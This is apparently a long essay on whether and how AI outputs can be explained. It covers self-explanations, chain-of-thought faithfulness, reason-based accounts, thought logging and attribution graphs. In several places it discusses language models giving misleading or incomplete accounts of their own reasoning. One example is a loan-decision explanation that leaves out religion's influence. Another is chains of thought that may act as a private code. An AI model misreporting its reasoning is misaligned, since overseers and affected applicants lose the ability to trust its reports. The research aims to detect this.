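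Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed software that translates a user's question into a run of an explanation algorithm and puts the result into words. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system, and 73% of the healthcare workers who evaluated it agreed that they would use it over existing systems. The preference for conversation is a good argument for a conversational interface, but it doesn't show that the model being explained should supply the content. Miller suggests keeping a separate, simpler model of the decision process just for explaining it, and doesn't require the explanation to be in natural language.

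One of Kellogg's own examples shows the risk of judging an explanation by how well it fits the reader's expectations. A small decision tree for identifying loblolly pines includes questions about needles and bark, and an attribution method gives the bark no importance. Kellogg, who relies on bark to identify trees, loses trust in the model. But both answers to the bark question lead to "no", so bark can't affect the result. The zero is correct and reflects a real difference between the model's method and Kellogg's. Kellogg would have preferred a fluent account that mentioned bark, but it would have been false.

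More recent defenders tend to claim less. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, describe a conversation in which the model infers what the user knows and adapts its explanations to that knowledge. In one hypothetical example, a chess model teaches a strong player a concept no human has used before, through puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability. They accept that such conversations may miss important behaviour, and prefer direct inspection of the network for high-stakes work with models that might deceive.

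*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the explanation then depends on the path of the conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues had suggested asking the model to end with a written summary that other people could check. Two auditors can then check the same summary, but the next auditor to question the model may still get a different one. This hardly matters for a single applicant, but a regulator comparing thousands of refusals needs the same questions asked about every file.

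### What a highlighted word cannot express

Stated reasoning can include inferences that no selection of words from the input contains. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Choosing "have fun" depends on the inference that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time, which the question doesn't state. In another example, a woman stands behind a laughing child on a swing, and the task is to decide whether it follows that a mother is playing with her daughter. It doesn't, because a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be a mother, but there is no word to highlight that would show this.

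*Teach Me to Explain* (2021) makes the general point that highlights are subsets of the input, while free text can add information from outside it. Better attribution methods won't remove this limit. The interaction term for the two premises about debt can show that the model's answer depended on having both, but we need a sentence to explain that one premise is a rule and the other is a case that falls under it.

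Stating an inference requires a sentence, but the sentence a model writes may not state the inference it made. Wiegreffe and colleagues stress that a large model trained both to answer and to imitate human rationales could learn the two tasks with little shared between them.

### Written steps as part of the cause

Reasoning models give defenders an argument that they didn't have for classifiers. If x is the loan file, r a possible chain of thought and a the answer, then

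P(a | x) = Σ over all r of P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

The chain appears in the second factor, so it helps determine the answer. This makes it part of the process that an attribution score measures from outside. Much of the influence of the planted hints described earlier passed through the chain.

The sentence-by-sentence method of Wei and colleagues rests on the same idea. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods. The pattern of dependence varied between models and subjects, so a step's position before the answer doesn't show how much it contributed. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answer the small model Qwen3-4B would give if interrupted changed during its reasoning for only 32% of questions.

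But the second factor still contains the whole file, and a text can help cause an answer without correctly describing how the answer came about. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which is mainly about using language models to explain human choices, ranks text that helps produce a prediction above text that is merely convincing. It would call that text an explanation only if it passed a test that can distinguish it from a plausible rationalization.

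### Before the answer, after it, or alongside it

People often speak of "the model's explanation" without saying when the model wrote it. The order determines what could have influenced what:

| Kind of self-explanation | Order of writing | Could this text influence the answer? | Could the written answer influence this text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | File, reasoning, answer | Yes | No |
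| Rationale requested afterwards | File, answer, rationale | No | Yes |
| Joint predict-explain | File, reasoning, then answer and explanation separately | The reasoning could, the explanation couldn't | No |

When a model is asked to explain an answer it has already given, the rationale has to fit that answer, and a capable model can usually write a plausible defence of either answer. Singh and colleagues consider these rationales especially prone to hallucination, and regard reasoning written before the answer as generally more faithful. The advantage is smaller if the model is already more likely to give one answer before it starts reasoning, because the reasoning may then only justify that answer.

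In an older design, one model wrote a rationale and a second model chose an answer after seeing only the rationale and the answer options, so anything else it learned about the question had to come from the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested how much accuracy this loses, using rationales written by people. On one set of commonsense questions, a model that saw only the rationale was right 69% of the time, compared with 81% for a model that also saw the question. Current reasoning models can still see the question when they answer, which improves accuracy but means the answer is no longer guaranteed to depend on the stated reasoning.

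The joint predict-explain method of Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, tries to stop the explanation from being a defence of the answer. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the conversation H and writes a reasoning text R.
2. The software adds the command "ANSWER" to H and R, and the model writes the answer A.
3. The software goes back to H and R, adds "EXPLAIN" instead, and the model writes the explanation E.

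In symbols, with a dot for joining texts,

R = LLM(H), A = LLM(H · R · ANSWER), E = LLM(H · R · EXPLAIN)

The model writes A and E separately, with neither in its context when it writes the other. Any agreement between them must therefore come from what they share.

The reasoning text doesn't have to be readable. In one test, five language models learned a fictional set of mortgage rules applied to real application data. For an applicant aged 25 to 34 with an income of $83,000, the reasoning was just "1,0,0,0,1". The explanation spelled this out: the loan was more than 79% of the property's value, the income was below $110,000, the applicant was no older than 34, the debt-to-income ratio was no higher than 40%, and therefore the lender issues the mortgage. Another test used a randomly generated decision tree with seven levels. The ranges below cover the five models, all trained on answers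 and explanations together:

| Task | Shared reasoning text? | Correct answers | Explanations reaching the correct result | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage rules | No | 81.0–86.5% | 93.5–99.0% | 82.0–87.5% |
| Mortgage rules | Yes | 97.0–100% | 97.0–100% | 100% |
| Random tree | No | 45.0–52.0% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
| Random tree | Yes | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |

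The third row clearly shows that an explanation can solve the problem correctly but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. The explanations worked through the tree and nearly always reached the correct result, while the answers, which the models had to give in one go, were no more accurate than coin tosses.

When the explanations and answers shared a reasoning text, the explanations for the random tree became less accurate, probably because the compressed text was less thorough than a full derivation. But they now contained the same mistakes as the answers, which is what an auditor needs to find the source of a wrong answer. Cahlik and colleagues also flipped random decisions, including the final one, in one model's reasoning texts, and almost all the changes carried over into the explanations and answers. They conclude that the model largely copies from the reasoning text. But since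 they also flipped the final decision, the answer may have followed that decision alone, regardless of the others.

These models had learned from examples in which the researchers knew the correct reasoning, and nobody has such examples for an ordinary loan officer's judgement. The method also has a gap, because the file is part of H and something in it could push the answer towards refusal without appearing in R or E. High agreement shows that the explanation matches the reasoning text, but not that the reasoning text includes everything that influenced the answer.

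### Sarkar's exoplanations

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's account of its own output isn't an explanation. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation would have to draw on facts about the process that produced the output, such as the training data, the learned weights or the internal activity. Sarkar says it is "theoretically impossible" for the new text to reflect those facts if the second run has no access to them. Asking for the answer and explanation in one prompt doesn't change this. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they appear to describe, and contrasts them with "mechanismal" explanations such as attribution scores.

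Sarkar cites as a warning the New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented citations. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. The example shows that a confident second answer can make a false first one more convincing, but ChatGPT's false claims were about court records, not about how it had produced its answers.

The argument's weakest premise is the one about access. According to *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), a model can rebuild its earlier internal states exactly from the text so far. So if the same model gets the same conversation plus a request for an explanation, the states that led to the answer are present again during the second run. Experiments would have to show whether the model can describe anything about them. A different model, or the same one without the original text, wouldn't have those states.

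In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what particular patterns of internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B respond to, and to predict how its output would change if researchers altered that activity or removed words from its input. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B generally did this better than other models. On descriptions of internal patterns, it scored 76 out of 100, against 70 for Qwen3-8B and 64 for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B reached 74 after the researchers aligned its internal representations with those of Llama-3.1-8B, so much of the copy's advantage may come from having a compatible format.

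That refutes the claim that it is "theoretically impossible", but the models had to be trained to do it, and the training examples came from existing interpretability methods, including deletion tests on the input. Stated explanations of this sort therefore still depend on attribution.

For models without such training, the evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model that had learned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment, a model's judgements about grammar matched its own word probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a model's self-explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, but that 5–15%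 of self-explanations were highly misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also offers a conceptual reply, proposing that a self-report counts as introspective if it gives insight into the model's inner functioning and is based on the model's internal activity while it writes the report. This definition doesn't require a direct or infallible view of the process, which many philosophers doubt that people have either. Sarkar grants that people's explanations of themselves usually work even though they rarely mention neural mechanisms.

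Sarkar also sees a use for exoplanations, as arguments that help users think critically about an output. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does, and the model can explain that without any insight into itself. A loan officer deciding whether a refusal is justified could use a list of considerations for and against it. The list would not help an applicant who wants to know whether religion played a part, and Sarkar's warning still applies to any untested rationale given in answer to that question.

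The objection has less force against reasoning written before the answer, because that reasoning is part of the process that produces the answer rather than a later account of it. A different objection is that readers may misunderstand what the text does.

### State over tokens

In a thought experiment by Levy and colleagues, you are solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you entered. Between resets, you can read the board, think and add one word. You would write down whatever helps you continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of your thinking. Someone who later read the board as an account of your thoughts could easily misunderstand them.

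They hold that a reasoning model is in a similar position, because only the text and what the model can recompute from it carry over from one token to the next. The tokens are therefore the state of the computation. They provide the information needed to continue the process, which is a different function from describing what has already happened.

Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number comes from multiplying and adding the earlier ones. Before reaching 42, it writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. It needs these numbers, but they don't show what it did with them, and another program could skip some and recalculate them internally. The researchers use the term "misconception of completeness" for the mistake of reading the list as the whole computation.

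The misconception of shared meaning is more troubling. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still report 42 at the end. A chain of thought might work like this too, with "I need to reconsider this approach" standing for something unrelated to reconsidering.

Miller's survey shows that people's explanations always leave out most causes, so incompleteness alone is not a strong objection. For example, someone who asks whether the program used the number 14 still gets a correct answer from the first list. An omission is serious when it concerns what the question is about, as when Claude's paragraph leaves out religion.

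To find out whether a model uses the steps in its chain of thought with roughly the meaning we read in them, rather than as a private code, researchers have to change the meaning of a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a reader takes the 24 in the second list for a mistake and corrects it to 14. The program subtracts 10, continues with 4, and gets 4 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 4 = 22 instead of 42. The correction makes sense to the reader but makes the result wrong, which reveals the code. Scoring the steps for importance would not reveal it, because the coded 24 is just as necessary as a plain 14 would be.

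Levy and colleagues themselves offer a reason to expect some shared meaning. Models learn from a great deal of ordinary language, in which a word like "therefore" usually precedes something that follows from what came before. An elaborate private code would go against that training or take extra computation. They leave open how strong this tendency is and see a lasting conflict between using the text for the model's computation and using it as an explanation for readers. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't require the text to be readable, while forcing the text into a clear English narrative might remove information the model needs for its next steps.

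## The case for explaining outputs by beliefs, goals and reasons

When a colleague leaves a meeting early, people who know her plans can explain that she wanted to catch the five o'clock train, even if she never said so. Some philosophers would explain AI outputs in the same way, whether or not the system writes anything about its reasons. This approach avoids relying on a chain of thought whose words may not mean what they seem to, but it requires some other ground for saying that a system believes or wants anything.

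### The intentional stance

The case usually starts with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you ask what its parts are for and assume that they work. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent and expect it to do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires.

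Dennett's favourite example was a chess program. Tracking the electrons in the computer or working through millions of lines of code would predict its next move very accurately, but would take an absurd amount of work. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules and the position. You can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to play one of the best four or so. Dennett counts anything we can usefully predict this way, over a wide range of its behaviour, as an intentional system, even if nothing inside it looks like a belief.

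Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies this idea to neural networks that advise on parole, loans and similar matters. A parole network's beliefs include the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it has learned. Suppose it rates people over 21 as high-risk if their offence scores above 8 out of 10. We can then predict that it will rate an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 as low-risk. Zerilli admits that the network's goal, to assign a risk score, is rather trivial, but without it we couldn't predict what the network will do from its beliefs.

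### Holding machines to the standard for officials

People reviewing a council's ban on tall buildings look for the two or three considerations that weighed most, such as a wish to protect the area's recreational facilities. They don't scan the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over an official's job, the same kind of explanation should normally be enough to assess its decisions. We can't follow the workings of a large neural network step by step, but the same is true of a brain. He asks that an explanation be short enough to understand and that it predict the machine's decisions at least as well as officials' stated reasons predict the officials' decisions.

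Attribution can meet this standard. Researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and an attribution method called LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background. It had learned to do so because most of the wolf photographs in its training data had snow. Zerilli interprets this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. This is a bad reason, because snow isn't a property of wolves, and we can see that from the explanation. If he is right, attribution scores do give reasons, and the argument against attribution fails at its third step.

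The word "belief" adds little here, though. "It answers 'wolf' when there is snow" is just as short and predicts just as well. Zerilli accepts that explanations without psychological vocabulary can also be enough if they are brief and predictive. His argument therefore supports short, tested explanations more than explanations of machines by beliefs and desires in particular.

Accurate predictions are also weak evidence that an explanation is complete. Religion changed Claude's approval rate only slightly in the paired loan files, so an explanation that mentioned only the applicants' finances could predict Claude's decisions far better than chance. Zerilli considers a related case in which a model uses criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, while the explanation cites race instead. He calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores.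 However, whether the model used race or those other factors may matter a great deal to a prisoner who wants to challenge the score.

Zerilli acknowledges that knowing a system's reason sometimes isn't enough. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. The likely cause is that hospitals treat them more aggressively, but a doctor who knew only the correlation couldn't tell whether a recommendation based on it was sound. Explaining a malfunction may also require examining the system's design closely. Zerilli also assumes that the networks are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is plausible for a program that only outputs risk scores, but a language model can write a misleading account of itself, so its honesty needs testing.

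### The person who acts on the advice

Zerilli mainly discusses judging a decision after the machine has made it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, consider someone who still has to decide. Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a system that ranks job applicants. He has put April, a Black woman, in his top three, but the system has not. Herbert knows that an independent body has accredited the system, and also that such systems can have hidden biases.

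A person can be responsible for an action under one description and not under another. If you switch on a light and, through a fault nobody could have foreseen, electrocute your neighbour, you are responsible for switching on the light but not for the electrocution. Likewise, if Herbert rejects April on the system's advice and cannot find out that the advice rests on her race and gender, he is responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues call this the epistemic condition on responsibility. April then has nobody she can fairly blame if the developers built the least biased system possible and could not have foreseen this result.

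The disagreement makes Herbert's position worse. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, which would make her strengths a reason not to hire her. Without an explanation, he can't tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. He could go by track records, but his and the system's may be equally good, and past applicants' outcomes are hard to use to establish which of them was right. If he uses the system only when it agrees with him, it adds nothing to his own judgment.

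Baum and colleagues conclude that Herbert needs the system's reasons so that he can weigh them against his own. They mean motivating reasons, which are the considerations an agent acts on, even if they are mistaken. For example, someone may eat spinach because they wrongly think it is rich in iron. Normative reasons are the facts that actually count for or against an action. To apply motivating reasons to machines, they loosen the definition so that any information that plays the right role in determining the output can qualify, even if the system isn't aware of it. The explanation must cite information that contributed to the output, though it can leave out minor factors.

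Herbert therefore needs accurate information about what influenced the ranking, in terms he can compare with his own considerations. A causal explanation could provide that, and Baum and colleagues accept that other kinds of explanation could also make responsibility possible if the person interprets them properly. The argument makes a strong case for telling Herbert why the system ranked April as it did, but it less clearly shows that the system has reasons in the ordinary sense.

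### Graff's objection

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that explainable AI (XAI) doesn't explain outputs by reasons, and attributes the opposite view to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues. Philosophers' accounts of reason explanation fall into two families, and Graff argues that XAI outputs don't qualify under either.

Causal or dispositional accounts identify an agent's reasons with states that cause the action or dispose the agent to perform it. But not every cause is a reason. A judge may give a harsher sentence because she slept badly, but lack of sleep is not her reason, because she doesn't take it to count in favour of severity. Motivating reasons involve a normative attitude, that of taking something to count in favour of an action. A black-box model has causal states, but Graff finds it unclear how these could ground such attitudes. The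 loosened definition of Baum and colleagues avoids this problem by not requiring awareness, but it leaves open what distinguishes a reason from any other influential piece of information.

According to interpretative views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff infers that whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and to assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. A heatmap might show that a parole network relied on a prisoner's age, but it wouldn't show why age should count, or whether it should still count for someone who is seriously ill. The network may also have no concern for public safety or fairness from which to work out the answers.

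Graff concludes that we should treat XAI outputs as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, because calling them reasons risks creating false expectations and possibly over-reliance. Still, the label is very tempting. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, observes that the usual grounds for wanting automated decisions explained often require information about reasons, which may be difficult or impossible to obtain from the systems. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that people will judge a system in normative terms once it appears to act for a reason. A lender that describes an attribution score as "the model's reason" may therefore lead applicants to assume that the model weighed the considerations for and against the loan.

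### Whether the objection applies to language models

Graff's argument concerns black-box classifiers and the methods that explain them. A language model can also state an aim and answer normative questions, such as whether it is fair to count debt against people with irregular incomes. A heatmap of the model's inputs can do neither, so Graff's conclusion about attribution is unaffected. But the premises about what the decision-maker lacks need to be reconsidered for language models.

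*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues for accepting a language model's own explanation of its answer. According to the paper, someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants considerations that would make sense of the answer if they were true, and a model can supply them. People have no more access than a model does to the mechanism behind their answers. On this view, a justification is correct when it fits the structure of its subject matter.

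That standard suits a question about lending, but Graff requires accurate answers about the decision-maker, and Claude's paragraph about the debt-to-income ratio did not give one. The main obstacle for language models is therefore answering accurately, whereas classifiers could not answer at all.

Some evidence suggests that models can be accurate about themselves. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models more often produced edits that did change it, and their edits increasingly targeted the evidence that people considered relevant. But when the prompt used a rationale to steer a model, the edits became smaller and more like human ones but less faithful. The test also concerns what would have changed the decision, which is a causal question, and a model could answer it correctly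 without regarding the deciding evidence as a good reason.

Graff's other interpretative requirement, recognisable concerns and beliefs, is easier to meet, at least in form. If a lender instructs a model to act as a prudent loan officer, its output will describe matching aims. A different instruction would produce different stated aims, but we can test whether a stated aim guides the model's decisions. If the stated aim is only repayment, adding a sentence about religion that has no bearing on repayment shouldn't change the decision, while new evidence that the applicant will repay should. If a model passes many such tests, we have better grounds for attributing concerns to it than to a parole network.

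Causal or dispositional accounts can also draw on more than a language model's responses to a consideration. The model may be disposed to cite the consideration, defend it against an objection and withdraw it when someone shows that it is irrelevant, which is closer to treating it as a reason. Whether these dispositions amount to a normative attitude depends partly on whether language models reason as people do. Graff's argument therefore doesn't rule out reason explanations of language models, but it sets conditions that a fluent answer alone can't meet.

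His warning about over-reliance applies even more strongly to self-explanations, because a language model's account looks much more like a reason than a heatmap does. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that self-explanations can be highly plausible and highly actionable even when their faithfulness is questionable. For instance, a loan officer might safely use one to find a figure worth checking, as long as the officer then checks it.

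### Living up to a stated reason

One reply to Zerilli's comparison with officials is that people are often wrong about their own reasons, so machines needn't do better. In one experiment, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

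Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that this evidence leaves out how giving a reason affects later behaviour. When participants in such an experiment later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another study, experimenters misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. The resulting change in attitude persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it. According to Peters, people who state a reason commit themselves to it, and others criticise them if they don't act on it. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face complaints if she then hires someone with even less. Stating the reason therefore makes her future decisions more predictable.

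The explanation methods that Peters discusses have no such effect. If LIME wrongly reports that a parole network uses age, the network won't start using age, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. Peters allows that people sometimes fail to act on their stated reasons, and he doesn't claim that they are always more transparent than machines. He says he knows of no study that directly compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions.

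A language model falls between the two. Within a conversation, a reason it states becomes part of its input and can influence its later answers. If it has just written that only finances matter, it may be less likely to bring up religion in the next reply. But a new application normally starts a new conversation, where the model no longer has that text and nobody holds it to what it wrote. A lender could put the stated policy into every prompt and check whether the decisions follow it, but then the lender would be regulating the decisions, rather than the model.

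This also helps the refused applicant less than the next one. If the manager invents a reason for a past rejection and then sticks to it, her explanation will be accurate for future decisions but still false for the past one.

### Logging what a system believes and wants

Dennett attributes beliefs on the basis of behaviour, whereas Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to find them in the system's internal workings. Beliefs are propositional attitudes, or stances towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. You can believe that it will rain, want it to rain or think rain 50% likely. Chalmers argues that we need both the proposition and the attitude to understand an AI system. If we know only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, we can't tell whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And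 a system that believes lenders often refuse a certain group is very different from one whose goal is to refuse that group.

His challenge to researchers is to build a thought logger, a second system that takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists its attitudes over time. He illustrates it with a chess player's log. On a loan file, a log in the same format might contain these entries:

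- Goal: approve only loans that borrowers will repay.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): this applicant will default.
- Goal: refuse this application.
- Action: refuse.

Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chalmers also proposes reason logging, which would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. An accurate link from "this applicant belongs to a minority religion" to "this applicant will default" would show the refused applicant what Claude's paragraph left out.

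The log would have to be selective, because anything that believes one proposition arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are currently active, or the most significant ones. The logger would also need a theory of which internal states count as which attitudes. Most such theories look at the information a state carries (what it reliably occurs with) and its use (what it goes on to affect). For example, an activity pattern that occurs when a file shows heavy debt, and makes a refusal more likely, might count as a judgement about debt. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows attitudes in a generalised sense, in which even a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

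Existing methods cover only small parts of this. In one experiment, researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so what they changed was not a robust belief about where the tower stands. Most methods also require someone to specify the proposition in advance, whereas a thought logger should be able to report attitudes nobody expected. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

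### Why internal readings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a model can identify attitudes without much broader tests of behaviour. They focus on probes, small classifiers used to predict a property of the input from a network's internal activity. If a probe can distinguish true input sentences from false ones, researchers may conclude that the model represents truth. They then ask whether the representation meets the conditions for belief. On one list, beliefs should mostly be true, fit together, occur across different subjects and guide what the system does.

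The probe may be detecting whether experts widely believe a sentence rather than whether it is true, since most true sentences are both. A more serious difficulty is that a probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones isn't designed to distinguish belief from acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and act on it throughout, without believing it. Accepted propositions also guide behaviour and have to fit together to some extent, so they may pass the same tests as beliefs. Philosophers distinguish the two by noting that beliefs respond to evidence and remain the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.

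A loan model, for example, might rely on the income stated in the file. One could test whether it believes the figure or only accepts it for the task by varying the size of the loan and, separately, the evidence for the figure. Similar tests could help identify the attitudes that matter to the applicant. If religion affects the decision because the model believes that members of one group are worse at repaying, strong evidence about this applicant's own repayments should weaken the effect. If the model instead has the goal of favouring another group, that evidence should make little difference.

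Friedman and Duede propose combining internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour across many contexts. They disagree with Chalmers less than it may seem, since he already counts how a state is used as evidence of its content. He also thinks the case for an internal representation is stronger when altering it changes the output in the expected way. He cites an experiment in which researchers changed a game-playing model's internal record of a square from black to white, and the model's moves changed accordingly. But this shows only how the model uses the record in one game. Logging that a model "believes" something, rather than "accepts" it, requires evidence from a wider range of situations.

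### Reasons computed from neurons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) present their method as a first step towards Chalmers's programme. They start from epistemic reasons, or reasons to believe something. Dark clouds, for example, are a reason to believe it will rain, and the stronger the reason, the more it raises the probability of rain. They treat each neuron, a small computing unit in a network, as a reason of this kind.

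The method takes a set of sample inputs w₁ to wₙ and runs each through the network. The neuron's activations on the samples form a list x₁ to xₙ, which is its reasons vector. Let b be the probability that each sample has at the outset, usually the same for all. The neuron then changes the probability of a proposition A, which is treated as the set of samples where A is true, to

b′(A) = Σ over samples k in A of [ e^(xₖ) b(wₖ) ] / Σ over all samples k of [ e^(xₖ) b(wₖ) ]

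The strength with which the neuron speaks for A compares the odds before and after:

strength = ½ log { [ b′(A) / b′(not A) ] / [ b(A) / b(not A) ] }

Suppose there are four loan files, two from borrowers who defaulted and two from borrowers who repaid. A neuron has activation 2 on both defaults and 0 on both repaid loans. The odds of default start at 1 to 1 and rise to e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The strength is ½ log e² = 1. A neuron with the opposite pattern would have strength −1 and count as evidence against default. Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding up their vectors.

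They tested the method on LeNet, a classic network that recognises handwritten digits, using 1,024 test images. Neurons in the early layers counted only weakly for or against a digit, while those in later layers counted more strongly. To check whether these strengths matched the network's behaviour, they altered 20 neurons in a hidden layer. For images of a given digit, they took the neurons that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations hard in the opposite direction. The network changed its answer every time for nine of the ten digits. Making it switch to a chosen digit was harder. Doing the same to the neurons that counted most strongly for that digit worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten.

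These interventions matter because the strength is computed only from the neuron's activations and the correct labels, so a neuron could strongly support "this borrower will default" even if the rest of the network ignored it. By Graff's standards, the result is a causal explanation with some information about what each neuron indicates. It doesn't show that the network takes anything to count in favour of its answer. This needn't contradict Hornischer and Leitgeb, since Graff is concerned with the reasons that motivate a decision, while they are concerned with what supports a proposition.

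The method also applies to language models. It can show, for instance, that a group of five neurons gives the strongest evidence that a prompt has a positive tone. For the loan files, one could look for neurons that give evidence for the proposition "this applicant belongs to a minority religion" and then alter those neurons to see whether the verdict changes. But somebody has to think of that proposition and choose suitable files first, so the method won't reveal a reason that nobody has thought to look for.

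## The case for explaining outputs by internal mechanisms

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it may have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" could change the answer in either case, and a model that had only memorised the answer could still write a convincing two-step explanation. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore hold that we can only establish why a model produced an output by examining its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that a model learns its strategies during training and that nobody programs them directly.

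Some questions about outputs can be answered without examining the model's internals. Comparing the paired loan files revealed the influence of religion, but it doesn't show how the sentence had its effect. Hornischer and Leitgeb's neuron method tests only propositions someone has already thought of, whereas attribution graphs, the best-known tool of the mechanistic approach, are meant to find unexpected steps.

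### How to make an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Haiku. The graphs of Walker and Ewetz connected pieces of text, while these connect units inside the network. The network's own neurons are awkward units because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore build a more readable substitute:

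1. *Replace.* Between the attention steps that combine information from different positions, a transformer has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. The researchers train a substitute for the MLPs, made of units called sparse features. (These are different from the input features that attribution methods score.) The training penalises the substitute for departing from the MLPs' outputs and for using too much activity at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million sparse features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
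2. *Correct.* The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever it gets wrong. They also copy the original model's attention weights and hold them fixed.
3. *Label.* They read passages of text that activate a sparse feature, check which next tokens it makes more likely, and give it a name such as "Texas". They group features that play similar roles.
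4. *Trace.* They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the parts of the graph that matter least.
5. *Intervene.* They suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The tracing step is simple arithmetic because fixing the attention weights makes the direct effects linear. If feature s has activity aₛ and a connection of weight w to feature t, its contribution is

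A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

and the contributions to t add up. Suppose "Texas" has activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", while "capital" has activity 3 and a weight of 0.4. Together they contribute 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. If "say Austin" becomes active above 1, it is active here. Reversing the activity of "Texas" would reduce the total to −2 + 1.2 = −0.8, so "say Austin" should switch off.

For the Dallas prompt, the results of the interventions mostly matched the graph's predictions. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku apparently used both the two-step inference and a shortcut.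 Someone who assumed it used only one could easily have missed this.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

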